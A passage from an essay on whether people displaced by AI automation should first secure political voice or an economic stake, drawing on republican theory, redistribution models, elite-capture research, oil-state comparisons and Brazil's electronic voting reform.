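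John Rawls was more concerned with the power of the rich. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he criticized welfare states that let a small class own most productive assets and then top up the incomes of the poor. He preferred a property-owning democracy, which spreads capital and education widely from the start. One reason was that he wanted political liberties to have "fair value", meaning that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly equal chances to influence policy and hold office, whatever their wealth. A country could pay everyone a comfortable AI dividend and still fail this test if a few owners of AI companies financed its politicians. Rawls also recommended public funding of elections. Rules of that kind might make wide ownership less necessary, but only if they survived the efforts of very rich people to weaken them.

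### Would a secret ballot be enough?

A landlord can punish a tenant for his vote only if he knows how the tenant voted. A secret ballot hides the vote, and it costs far less than giving every tenant a farm. By Blackstone's reasoning, it should have been enough to justify letting poor people vote. He knew that Venice used secret ballots and thought they might prevent intrigue, but he discussed them only for votes inside Parliament, where he rejected them because constituents needed to judge their members. Britain introduced the secret ballot for its elections in 1872, and a 1958 ballot reform in Chile weakened landlords' control over their workers' votes.

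A secret ballot hides how people vote, but they cannot strike, run for office or organize a union in secret, and without such activities they may have nobody worth voting for. Politicians can also reward or punish a whole village for how it voted overall, and in many countries they still trade benefits for votes. Nor does a secret ballot protect people from a payer who wants to stop paying them however they vote. The secret ballot therefore defeats the argument for denying poor people the vote, but it leaves much of the argument for giving them property intact.

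### A grant and a secure holding

People are less dependent when their income comes from many different people. Adam Smith pointed out in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a tradesman with a hundred customers does not depend absolutely on any one of them, which answers part of Jefferson's worry about craftsmen. Workers who can choose among many employers have some of the same protection. If everyone lived on one national dividend, they would all depend on a single payer.

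According to Blackstone, English law barred anyone from sitting in the House of Commons while receiving a pension from the crown for a fixed number of years or "during pleasure", meaning for as long as the king chose to pay it. The rule he describes did not cover pensions for life. The size of the pension made no difference, because the king's power to end or renew it made its holder dependent.

Land can be insecure too. Harrington describes how Roman emperors gave soldiers land for life on condition that they served in war. This gave the soldiers an economic stake, but it tied them to the emperor. Blackstone describes a similar trick in English elections. A landowner could give a man a freehold to qualify him to vote, with a private agreement to take it back. The law therefore disregarded such grants and required most voters to have held their land for twelve months.

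A person's means are secure when other people would find it hard to take them away. An official can stop a discretionary benefit with a letter, and a legislature can cut a benefit in its annual budget. But a government normally needs legal authority to take someone's farm or shares, and normally has to pay compensation. The republican argument therefore supports property, or a constitutionally guaranteed income, much more strongly than it supports an ordinary benefit.

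But owners who sell their shares in a bad year become dependent again, and rich buyers may end up with most of the shares. Jefferson's draft would have given no second grant to someone who had owned 50 acres and lost them. A monthly payment that recipients cannot sell avoids this problem, but leaves them relying on the payer. A government could instead give people shares they cannot sell, though they would still rely on it to record ownership honestly and pass on the profits.

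### Who protects the property?

All property depends on someone to enforce it. Ireton said in *The Putney Debates* that "Constitution founds property", and he feared new voters would change the constitution and abolish property. His point also applies to owners without a vote, who have to trust other people to respect what they own. Rainborough described rich landowners who sat in Parliament and drove poor neighbors from their homes. Petty called a wide franchise "the only means to preserve all property".

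Noah Webster thought widespread property ownership would protect people's other rights. In a 1787 pamphlet excerpted in *The Founders' Constitution*, he wrote that if Americans owned their land outright, their worries about jury trials and freedom of the press were "totally groundless". Eleven years later, Congress made some criticism of the government a crime, although landownership was still widespread. That law expired in 1801, after its opponents won an election.

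Harrington thought landowners could protect themselves because they controlled the food and men an army needed. Citizens whose only property is an entry in a government's share register would have nothing comparable to withhold. Rousseau relied on the state instead. He wanted each citizen to be "perfectly independent of all the rest" but "very dependent on the city", and he held that the community's right to land took priority over any owner's. He could accept this dependence because his citizens made the laws themselves. Pettit likewise argues that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share control of it equally. For Rousseau and Pettit, economic independence is safe only when people also have political voice.

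Paine, who wanted every citizen to have some property by right, thought political change had to come first. He wrote that people had neglected this right for so long that nobody could claim it until after "a revolution in the system of government."

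## Why voters often do not redistribute

Supporters of the voice-first view, like Paine, expect people to claim a share of their country's wealth once they have political power. In nearly every country most people have less than the average income, because a few very high incomes pull the average up. A majority would therefore gain if the government taxed everyone at the same rate and shared the money equally. Democracies tax and spend heavily, but many redistribute far less than would benefit the majority, and some of the most unequal redistribute the least.

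### How much a majority should want

Meltzer and Richard (1981), in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, set out the standard model of what a majority will choose. As in the model of the franchise, everyone pays the same tax rate and gets the same payment back. Voters know that higher taxes lead people to work less, which leaves less money to share. Poorer voters prefer higher rates. The median-income voter's preferred rate wins because the poorer half of voters would side with that voter against any lower rate, and the richer half would do so against any higher one.

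*Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) gives a voter's income after tax and transfer as (1 − τ)y + τȳ − C(τ)ȳ. Here y is the voter's own income, ȳ is the mean income, τ is the tax rate and C(τ) is the share of income lost because taxes discourage work. If this loss is τ²/2, raising the rate slightly costs the voter y and brings in ȳ − τȳ per unit of increase. The voter's preferred rate makes these equal, so τ = 1 − y/ȳ. A majority therefore chooses the median voter's preferred rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of median to mean income.

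| | Moderate gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Median income | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean income | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Tax rate the majority chooses | 25% | 83% |
| Tax the median voter pays | 15,000 | 16,667 |
| Payment the median voter receives | 17,500 | 58,333 |
| Median voter's final income | 62,500 | 61,667 |

The median voter in the second country starts with a third as much as the median voter in the first but ends up with nearly the same amount.

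The gap between median and mean income is only one kind of inequality. Acemoglu and colleagues compare a society where equal thirds of the population have incomes of 2, 3 and 7 with one where they have 0, 4 and 8. The mean is 4 in both. In the first society, the median voter earns 3 and wants a tax rate of 25 percent. The second society is more unequal, but its median voter earns the mean income and wants no tax.

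Meltzer and Richard also consider a median voter who does not work. That voter picks the tax rate that raises the most revenue, and goes no higher because that would discourage the people who still work. An automated economy would have many such voters and few workers to discourage, so the model implies more redistribution than any democracy has yet chosen. But the model has no capital, so it leaves out owners who respond to a tax by investing less or moving their money abroad. It also assumes that the government does what the median voter wants.

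### Do unequal countries redistribute more?

The economic historian Peter Lindert found that unequal countries often redistribute less, and called this the Robin Hood paradox. Researchers have tested the 1981 Meltzer-Richard model many times, with mixed results that depend heavily on how they measure inequality and redistribution.

*Why is there so little redistribution?* (Lind 2005) reviews the early tests. Meltzer and Richard found support for their theory in postwar US data, but a later study with a longer data series and better methods did not reproduce the result. Gouveia and Masia compared US states over time and found that those with a wider gap between mean and median earnings redistributed less. Borge and Rattsø found the opposite in Norwegian local government, where councils in areas with more unequal incomes relied more on property taxes and less on flat charges that cost rich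 and poor the same.

Many comparisons between countries measured inequality after taxes and benefits, because those figures were the easiest to get. This biases the test against the model, since heavy redistribution lowers the inequality that is supposed to cause it. Lind showed this with 1,000 imaginary societies whose tax rates he chose at random. Inequality had no influence on taxes in any of them, yet the societies with high inequality after tax had low taxes.

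Branko Milanovic avoided that mistake by using household surveys, mostly from rich countries, that record income before tax. He measured redistribution by how much taxes and benefits raised the income share of the poorest fifth or the poorest half. Countries with more inequality before tax redistributed more, as the model predicts. But the same pattern appears in Lind's random societies, because a tax cannot shift much income toward the poor where they already have nearly an equal share. Milanovic's result may therefore be only weak evidence about how voters behave.

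Moene and Wallerstein examined each type of spending separately in rich democracies. Wider wage gaps had no clear relation to spending on pensions and health, but were associated with lower spending on unemployment benefits and other replacements for lost income. Lind concluded that the basic model may not be entirely wrong but leaves most of what happens unexplained.

Later research has not supported the model either. *Income Redistribution Around the Globe* (Enami and Lustig, 2025) used 100 observations from 77 countries, more than nine in ten of them low- or middle-income. It counted sales taxes and subsidies as well as income taxes and cash benefits, and avoided using the same inequality figure as both cause and effect. It found more redistribution where people in the middle earned more relative to the top tenth, the reverse of the model's prediction. Democracies also redistributed less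 than other countries once other differences were taken into account. Most of the countries appear only once, so the results mainly compare different countries, which may differ in ways the data do not capture.

However, Coady finds that taxes and benefits have increasingly reduced inequality over the past four decades. This may have happened without voters asking for it, because existing progressive taxes and benefits redistribute more when earnings spread apart or unemployment rises, even if the law does not change.

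### What democratization changes

The voice-first view depends mainly on whether countries redistribute more after people gain political voice, and less on whether unequal democracies redistribute more than equal ones. Acemoglu and colleagues studied this by following the same countries from 1960 to 2010, so that permanent differences between countries could not distort the comparison. Their tax data include 92 switches into or out of democracy.

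Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16 percent in the long run, for instance from 16 percent of GDP to about 18.6. Revenue showed no unusual change before democratization and peaked about 15 years afterwards. The effect on inequality was much less certain. One of the main estimates is that the Gini coefficient after taxes and transfers fell by about 3 points out of 100 in the long run, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change, and other estimates are smaller. The researchers caution that they have not shown that democracy caused these changes, because something else may have changed when these countries became democratic.

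One possible reason is that governments spend the extra revenue on the middle class, state employees or elite universities rather than on the poor. Secondary-school enrollment rose after democratization, but schooling helps poorer families largely by raising what their children can earn, so it would help them less if employers no longer needed their children's work. Elites may also prevent democratization where voters would redistribute most, leaving researchers to observe only the cases where voters would redistribute less.

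These results support part of the voice-first case. New democracies collect more tax revenue, but poor people cannot count on receiving it just because they can vote.

### Why a majority may hold back

The political scientist Michael Wallerstein, whom Bellani and Ursprung quote in their survey of this research, thought the puzzle of why voters often do not redistribute was difficult because it has so many possible answers. Several may be true at once, and automation would not affect them all in the same way.

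Poor people vote less than rich people in many democracies, so the median voter is often richer than the median citizen. In the first country in the table, the chosen tax rate would fall from 25 to 10 percent if the median voter earned 72,000 instead of 60,000, and to zero at 80,000. In the second country, the rate would still be 67 percent even if the median voter earned twice the median income. Unequal turnout therefore matters less when a small group receives most of the income, as it might after automation. But unions have often helped get poorer people to vote, and they would lose members as jobs disappeared.

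Elections also decide many things besides taxes. Lind describes models by John Roemer in which a secular left-wing party faces a religious right-wing one. To win secular voters who dislike high taxes, the left must promise lower taxes than its poorer supporters want. Some poor religious voters choose the right despite its tax policy. Lind cites evidence that religious activity goes with opposition to redistribution in many countries, and that racial divisions have a similar effect in the United States and Denmark. Enami and Lustig found more redistribution in ethnically divided countries, so the pattern may not hold in poorer parts of the world.

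Lind found that in US states, inequality within racial groups increased support for redistribution, while inequality between groups reduced it. This suggests that racial divisions could become less of an obstacle to redistribution if AI impoverished people of every group, but a greater one if it mainly impoverished a minority that other voters already distrusted.

Whether voters redistribute depends largely on whether people in the middle side with the poor or the rich. Noam Lupu and Jonas Pontusson argued in 2011 that middle-income voters support redistribution when their incomes are close to those of the poor and far from those of the rich. The evidence is inconsistent. Acemoglu and colleagues found that democratization raised taxes more where the poor were close to the middle, but inequality after taxes and transfers rose too, which suggests that the middle class took money from both the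 rich and the poor. A majority could do this by taxing everyone and spending the money on services that mainly its own members use.

If automation left most people living on the same public payment, the middle and the poor would have nearly identical interests, and this obstacle to redistribution would largely disappear. Redistribution could be harder in the years before that, because office workers who still had good salaries, or shares in AI companies, might oppose taxes that would help people who had already lost their jobs.

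Moene and Wallerstein explain their findings by treating welfare as insurance. Employed people vote for unemployment benefits in case they lose their own jobs, and they want less of this insurance when their incomes are lower, just as they buy less of other things. Fear of automation could greatly strengthen this motive, but only while people don't know whose jobs will go. Once some jobs have gone for good and others look safe, people who still have work are no longer insuring themselves by paying for those who don't, so a public that relied on this motive would do better to act early.

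Some people with below-average incomes oppose redistributive taxes because they expect to become richer. Bénabou and Ok showed that this can be rational even for a majority. Suppose five people earn 20,000, 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 200,000 this year and expect to earn 50,000, 65,000, 75,000, 80,000 and 95,000 next year. The median earner is 20,000 below the average now but expects to be 2,000 above it next year. Three of the five would therefore lose from a redistributive tax that started next year. According to Lind, several studies find that people who expect higher incomes are less favorable to redistribution, although it is hard to tell whether their expectations are reasonable. Permanent automation would weaken this explanation because few people could expect work to raise their incomes above the average, though some might still hope that investing would.

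*Value in equality* (Grimalda, Brunetti and Marino, 2025) reports experiments on why people accept inequality. How hard people thought the poor worked mattered most. The experiments gave only limited support to the idea that people oppose taxing the rich because they expect wealth to trickle down. Automation could change judgments about how hard the poor work in either direction. It is hard to call someone lazy when a machine has taken over their entire occupation, but voters who still work may resent neighbors who have been out of work for ten years.

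Voters may not support more redistribution simply because inequality rises. *Demand for redistribution in the age of inequality*, a book chapter on Western democracies, argues that changes in party politics and strained public budgets have eroded support for important redistributive parts of the welfare state. On this account, there is little reason to expect an ambitious response to inequality unless attitudes become much more egalitarian. AI profits could relieve the strain on budgets if governments managed to tax them.

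### How elites can capture a democracy

Voters may also want redistribution but not get it because rich people have more influence over the government. In the second country in the table, someone with an income of 5 million would lose about 4.1 million a year from the tax the majority prefers, while the median voter would gain about 42,000. That person could profitably spend up to 4.1 million a year on lobbying, campaign donations or friendly newspapers to prevent the tax. Few people with an income of 20,000 could spend anything comparable, and each would be tempted to leave the effort to others.

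Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, built a model of this contest. Their earlier commitment model assumed that citizens set taxes once they could vote. In the 2008 model, a small elite can buy actual power to offset the formal power it loses, and its members choose how much to spend on influence in each period. The citizens' power comes from their numbers and from their ability to organize, which varies unpredictably. In a democracy, the vote gives them an additional advantage. The stronger side chooses economic policy and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

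The policy in dispute is whether employers may hold wages down. If there are 1,000 citizens for each member of the elite, and holding wages down wastes nothing, each member of the elite gains 1,000 times what each citizen loses. In the model only the elite finds it worthwhile to spend money on power.

If money buys as much influence in a democracy as it does under elite rule, the elite spends exactly enough more to cancel the advantage citizens get from the vote. Suppose that advantage is worth 100 units of power, a unit costs 1 million, and the elite consists of 50 families. Each family then spends 2 million more under democracy, the elite is as likely as before to get the policy it wants, and citizens' wages don't rise. If money buys less influence in a democracy, the elite offsets only part of the citizens' advantage, and citizens gain.

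Making the vote somewhat more powerful can increase the elite's chance of control, because the elite has more to lose from democracy and spends more to prevent it. But if the vote gives citizens a large enough advantage, the elite may no longer find that spending worthwhile, and democracy can become permanent.

In an extension of the model, overturning democracy is harder than influencing economic policy. The result is what Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy, in which elections continue, perhaps for a long time, while economic policy mostly favors the elite. The elite may even get its way on wages more often than it would without elections, because its spending also gives it a chance to end democracy. This last result is possible but not a general law, since it depends on a technical assumption about how citizens' power varies.

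Acemoglu and colleagues found some evidence of capture in their cross-country data. Democratization tended to increase inequality where a few people owned most of the land. This pattern could have other causes, since countries with unequal landownership differ from others in many ways. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite research on the Indian state of Maharashtra, which found that policy favored landlords in areas where traditional landlords were powerful, because they controlled how their workers voted. Capture there depended on the workers' lack of material independence, as republican writers would have expected.

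Automation would remove one of the elite's motives in this model, because owners who need no workers gain nothing from low wages. They would still want to avoid taxes on AI profits, and the model's reasoning also applies to any policy that divides a rich minority from everyone else. In most other respects, automation would make elite control more likely. The model predicts more of it when the elite is smaller, has more to gain, or gets more influence for its money. AI could cause all three by concentrating profits in a few companies and making surveillance and propaganda cheaper.

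If the loss of labor leverage made citizens less able to organize by some fixed amount, the elite could spend less money and keep the same chance of control. Further declines in citizens' ability to organize would increase that chance only after the elite's spending had fallen to zero. The public could therefore become much weaker for some years before policy moved against it.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that democratic reform is more likely to last if it comes with other changes that reduce what the elite can gain from political control or make that control harder to get. Spreading ownership of AI companies could reduce the gains, much as land reform makes a coup less tempting in their earlier work. Rules against buying political parties would make control harder to get. Their example of reforming political and economic institutions at once is England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which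 gave Parliament much more power over the crown and abolished trading monopolies and other privileges. But Parliament represented men who already had property, so 1688 is a weaker guide for people who start with neither wealth nor votes.

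## What is left of each argument when labor is not needed

In Acemoglu and Robinson's models, elites make concessions because other people can hurt them. If machines did the work and much of the policing, both the voice-first and the stakes-first view would need an account of what else would stop someone from taking away people's votes or dividends.

### The transition paradox

Sterri argues in *AI and the Transition Paradox* that finding a way to replace wages is easier than getting governments to do it. Governments could tax companies and property to pay a basic income, as OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, has proposed, and many retired people already live happily on something similar. In Sterri's account, people won welfare states and shorter working hours through organized struggle. They could stop production by striking, elites feared revolution, especially after 1917, and full employment gave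 workers more bargaining power. Sterri's paradox is that the more workers AI replaces, the harder it becomes for people to win the institutions they need.

People who lost their jobs would also compete for the remaining ones, which would push down wages and weaken unions. Governments rely heavily on taxing wages and consumption, so they would lose revenue just as more people needed support. They could tax capital instead, but Sterri points out that they did little to tax capital and land even when organized labor was at its strongest.

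Sterri contrasts this account with the psychologist Steven Pinker's. Pinker argues that countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they get richer because people want more of these things. But the countries that got richer also needed healthy and educated workers, so the trend fits both explanations.

People who act early can still strike for protection, but if they wait until the losses are obvious, they may have only their votes. Sterri doubts that votes would be enough, because unemployed people might lose faith in politics or blame immigrants instead of demanding a basic income. They could also do little to resist anyone who tried to take the vote away.

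### States that live on oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) develop the comparison with rentier states. They expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to stop investing in people, as some oil states have, and call this the intelligence curse. Competition between countries would make it worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind its rivals.

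They also suggest tracking the share of public revenue that comes from AI companies to tell whether the curse is taking hold. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's public revenue in 2022, whereas oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. A government that relied on AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil would depend much less on its citizens' earnings.

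But oil states differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with natural resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 and most people remained in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

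If that is right, Omanis got their hospitals because of a threat that Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to largely remove. They conclude that "democracy is likely a necessary precondition" for escaping the curse. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

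Some researchers doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Countries with a lot of oil may be undemocratic for other reasons, so Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed the same countries over time. They found no link between greater dependence on oil or minerals and the loss of democracy. *The Big Oil Change* reexamined their data and concluded that they might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Its explanation is that foreign companies took most of the oil profits until governments in developing countries captured them in the 1970s.

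If the same holds for AI, the resource curse would be most likely in the few countries whose governments can tax or control the leading AI companies. Elsewhere, the profits would go abroad, and governments would still need their citizens' taxes but would have less to collect. The research on oil is also mainly about autocracies that fail to become democracies, and less about established democracies breaking down. People therefore have a reason to secure political voice before AI revenue arrives, and some hope that the voice they already have will last.

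The comparison may still understate the danger. Oil states need people to run the army and the administration, and because oil runs out, their rulers have a reason to develop other industries. Neither would be true of a fully automated economy.

### When governments needed mass armies

Taxes on the rich rose most steeply when governments needed millions of soldiers. Before 1914, even countries with an income tax never charged high earners more than 10 percent, political scientist Kenneth Scheve told Stanford News in *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*. Countries that mobilized mass armies for the First World War adopted top rates above 70 percent during or just after it. Sterri overlooks this period in claiming that governments did little to tax capital.

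*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2010) compared countries that fought in the First World War with countries that did not. Mass mobilization was associated with a notable shift of taxes toward the rich. Without war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government was systematically associated with a large shift. This counts against the voice-first view. Cross-country data since 1960 suggest that democracies tend to collect more tax, but voters may get a bigger state without making the rich pay a much larger share of its cost.

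Scheve and Stasavage think the war changed people's minds about fairness, persuading them that if poor men had to risk their lives, rich men should at least pay. On this explanation, the soldiers' sacrifice gave them a claim without their having to threaten anyone, but people who are not needed would lack that claim. *Taxation as Compensation*, a New Rambler Review piece on Scheve and Stasavage's later book, reports their prediction that taxes on the rich will rise again only if supporters find "compensatory arguments compatible with an era of peace". People whose writing trained AI systems, or whose jobs those systems took over, might have such an argument.

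*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) argues that technology first created and then ended the need for mass armies. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land around it. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Trains could supply millions of men, and armies grew to as much as a tenth of a country's population. In data on 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000, armies became much larger after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war. They became smaller after about 1970, when guided missiles made large forces less useful, though the evidence for missiles is weaker than for railways.

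The great powers have needed far fewer soldiers for half a century, and those that were democracies have kept both elections and welfare states. This is the closest historical test of what happens when ordinary people lose a major source of leverage, and the result is moderately encouraging. But nearly all of those people still worked and paid taxes, so the test shows only that democracy can survive the loss of one source of leverage.

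### Would owners keep paying?

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that elites have always depended on workers. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food. Industrial elites needed workers, and riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. Once AI and robots replace workers, Carvalho writes, elites will have no incentive to support a basic income, and they may reverse earlier reforms such as public education. He calls this scenario a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but catastrophic.

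Some owners might also avoid ordinary taxes by producing what they need themselves. A family that owns a car factory today pays tax when it earns profits, employs people and buys things. Carvalho imagines the family converting the factory to make robots that grow its food and clean its house. It would then buy and sell very little, leaving few transactions to tax. A government could still tax the land, energy or robots, so this is a problem for existing taxes more than for taxation in general.

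AI companies could gain the power workers had lost. Carvalho points out that a company supplying much of a country's artificial labor could cut off the supply, with the same effect as a general strike. A government that depended on such companies for revenue would also have to bargain with them over how it spent the money.

Owners may still want customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) models an economy ruled by owners, so workers cannot gain anything by voting. People buy one unit of each good, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has a single owner who can mass-produce it. AI has replaced all skilled workers, and everyone else earns the same basic wage.

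Suppose every good sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to make, and each worker earns 10. Workers buy the first ten goods, and the owner of the twelfth sells them nothing. A tax of one third on all owners' profits would fund a payment of 2 to each worker, who could then buy twelve goods. The owner of the twelfth good would keep about 0.33 per worker after tax instead of nothing, so they would support a basic income. The owner of the fifth good already sells to everyone and would only lose from the tax.

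The outcome depends on which owners have power. If the owner of a luxury good decides, workers get a basic income, provided the state can collect the tax. If owners compete by lobbying, the policy that gives them the highest total profit wins. In the example, the tax reduces their total profit from 5 to 4 per worker, so the no-tax policy wins and workers receive nothing.

The payment in the model also does little for people whose labor is worthless, because it is proportional to what workers still earn. If the wage fell from 10 to 1, the same tax would fund a payment of only 0.2. With no wages, there would be no sales to workers, no profits from those sales and no payment. Owners as a group cannot get richer by giving people money to spend in their shops. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that welfare likewise gives recipients no leverage as consumers, because the people who pay for it could keep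 the money and spend it themselves.

The owners Saint-Paul describes could also keep their customers by blocking AI and continuing to employ skilled people. He suggests that this could be a more credible commitment than a basic income. An owner may find ways to avoid a tax on profits, but if production needs skilled workers, the owner can't produce anything without paying them. A ban on AI would preserve labor leverage for as long as the ban lasted.

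### Fast collapse or slow decay

Leicht describes three views of what would happen to democracy and welfare after full automation. On the "thin veneer" view, both depend entirely on people's power to strike or revolt, and would disappear with it. On the "deep utopia" view, people share more as they grow richer, and AI would make it very cheap to give everyone a comfortable life. Leicht prefers a "thick veneer" view, in which habits and shared values would keep institutions working for some time but would eventually wear away.

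Leicht expects people to gradually stop seeing welfare as shared insurance, and thinks a small class of owners might come to see everyone else as freeloaders. Cuts could then come slowly, and nobody would have the leverage to reverse them. Leicht thinks even optimists should be cautious, because by the time the evidence proved them wrong, it might be too late to act.

Leicht argues that small sums are not safe from cuts, citing the United States' decision to cut its foreign aid, which cost little relative to the country's wealth and by many accounts did a great deal of good. The recipients had no labor leverage over American taxpayers, but they also had no votes in American elections, so the case fits the voice-first view just as well.

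Pensioners cannot strike, yet public pensions are among the most secure payments in many democracies. Pensioners vote, which again supports the voice-first view. But their pensions are also protected because younger voters expect to grow old and most pensioners paid in during their working lives. People who had never worked would have votes but not these other protections.

### What power would remain

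Ownership is the most obvious source of power that does not depend on labor. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to people who own capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. Either way, it argues, humans as a whole would stay in charge. But the essay accepts that economic power would then belong to a small fraction of people, so its argument addresses the fear that AI will displace everyone but does not help those who own nothing.

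The essay also suggests waiting to deal with these problems until they appear, since they would develop slowly, and by then people would understand them better and have AI to help. That is reasonable if everyone is losing power, because everyone would then want to fix the problem, but it is much less reassuring if the people able to fix it are gaining from it.

Widely held shares might be safer than a government dividend because rich people own shares too. Canceling small shareholdings would alarm large owners, who would probably welcome a cut to the dividend. This protection depends on citizens holding the same kind of shares as large owners, since a government could more easily cancel a special class of citizens' shares without touching anyone else's property.

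Some work may remain because people want other people to do it. Leicht thinks such jobs would give workers real leverage, unlike jobs that exist mainly to pay welfare. But someone has to be able to pay for them. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always prefer human teachers, that would not give a government a reason to fund schools. The law could also reserve certain tasks for people, such as judging cases or commanding troops. Those people could refuse an unlawful order, though only until somebody changed the law.

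Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought whose views Qureshi summarizes, shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry that votes could lose their effect even if no one abolished elections. An election changes a government because officials, police and soldiers act on the result. If automated systems did their jobs, the result would matter only if those systems obeyed the winner. Political voice would then have to include some control over the systems.

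Owners might also have more reason to resist voters. *Is Democracy a Fad?* describes Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that industry brought the interests of elites and ordinary people closer together. Landowners had done little work and lived on what farmers produced, so farmers had an interest in dividing up the land. A data center that ran without staff would be similar, because voters could take it over without needing its owners to do anything.

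### How long each protection would have to last

Suppose the public has enough leverage left to win either a payment of 1 a year, starting now, or political voice, which it could later use to vote itself the same payment. Assume a discount factor of 0.97 a year and, for illustration, some invented survival rates. If a payment without voice has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.97 × 0.95), or about 12.7. If voice raises that chance to 99 percent, the payment is worth about 25.2. After thirty years, the payment has a 21 percent chance of still existing without voice and a 74 percent chance with it.

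Voice may not last either. Let v be its chance of surviving each year and d the number of years before the payment starts. If the public loses its voice before the payment starts, it gets nothing. If it loses its voice later, the payment continues, but the payment's chance of surviving each year falls from 99 to 95 percent. Taking voice first is then worth (0.97v)ᵈ × [1 + 0.9603(1 − v) × 12.74]/(1 − 0.9603v), where 0.9603 is 0.97 × 0.99.

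| Yearly chance that voice survives | Payment starts at once | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.2 | 21.6 | 18.6 |
| 99% | 22.8 | 18.6 | 15.2 |
| 98% | 21.1 | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| 95% | 18.4 | 12.2 | 8.1 |

Taking the money first is worth 12.7, so permanent voice is better even if the public waits ten years for the payment. With a ten-year wait, the two are worth the same if voice has a 98 percent chance of surviving each year. If that chance is 95 percent, money is clearly better with a ten-year wait and slightly better with a five-year wait.

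The answer also changes if people keep the vote but it has little effect. If voice raised the payment's yearly chance of survival only from 95 to 96 percent, the payment with permanent voice would be worth 14.5 if it started now and 10.7 if it started in ten years. The public should take the economic stake first if it can get one that is secure without voice. Shares with a 99 percent chance of surviving each year would be worth 25.2 if the public received them immediately.

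But if Carvalho is right about elites, a payment without voice might have only an 85 percent chance of surviving each year, which would make it worth 5.7. Even voice with a 95 percent chance of surviving would then be the better choice after a ten-year wait, because it would be worth 6.4, as long as it still protected the payment as well as before.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a public that takes the money first can never win a political voice later. If it has some chance of doing so, taking the money first is worth more than the figures show. Sterri's paradox implies that this chance would shrink with every year of automation.

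## What happened when people gained the vote

It is hard to tell whether votes bring economic gains, because people have usually won the vote when they were already powerful. If a movement strong enough to win the vote also gets better schools, the movement's strength may be the cause rather than the vote. In Brazil, however, millions of poor voters gained influence in the 1990s without having fought for it.

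### Brazil's uncounted votes

Brazilians used to vote for state legislators by writing a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot. About 23 percent of adults could not read or write a simple note, and roughly a quarter of the votes cast were blank or invalid. New electronic machines let voters type a number, see the candidate's photograph and correct mistakes. The government adopted the machines to count votes faster and more cheaply, and their chief designer called the fall in invalid votes "a surprise".

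In 1998 the government had only enough voting machines for the largest municipalities, so it used them in those with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared 265 otherwise similar municipalities just above and just below this cutoff. The machines raised valid votes from about 78 to 90 percent of votes cast. Turnout did not change, and the two groups had no such gap in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines. Valid votes rose by about 15 percentage points where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was low.

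Fujiwara then compared spending in Brazil's 27 states. In a state where 80 percent of voters lived in places above the limit, most voters switched to machines in 1998 and the rest in 2002. Where only 20 percent lived in such places, most voters switched in 2002. If the machines affected spending, the first state should have moved ahead in spending after 1998, and the second should have caught up after 2002.

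A complete switch to voting machines raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, compared with an average share of 9.9 percent. Poor Brazilians rely on public health care more than rich ones do. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share of babies born underweight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7 percent. There was no such improvement among better-educated mothers.

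Total state spending did not clearly change. The extra health money came mainly from administration and planning, and the accounts do not show who lost out as a result. Brazil's federal government controlled income taxes and most cash benefits, so the study cannot show whether the new voters would have taxed the rich to pay themselves an income.

Politicians responded to the new voters even though nobody had threatened them to win the vote. These voters had the same labor leverage before and after the voting machines arrived, so leverage cannot explain why spending changed. But it may have made politicians more willing to respond.

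### Women outside paid work

American women in the early twentieth century are the closest historical case to voters whose labor is not in demand. Most married women had no paid job, so they could not strike. Women gained the vote at different times in different places, beginning with Wyoming Territory in 1869. By the time the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women nationwide in 1920, 29 of the 48 states had already given them at least partial voting rights.

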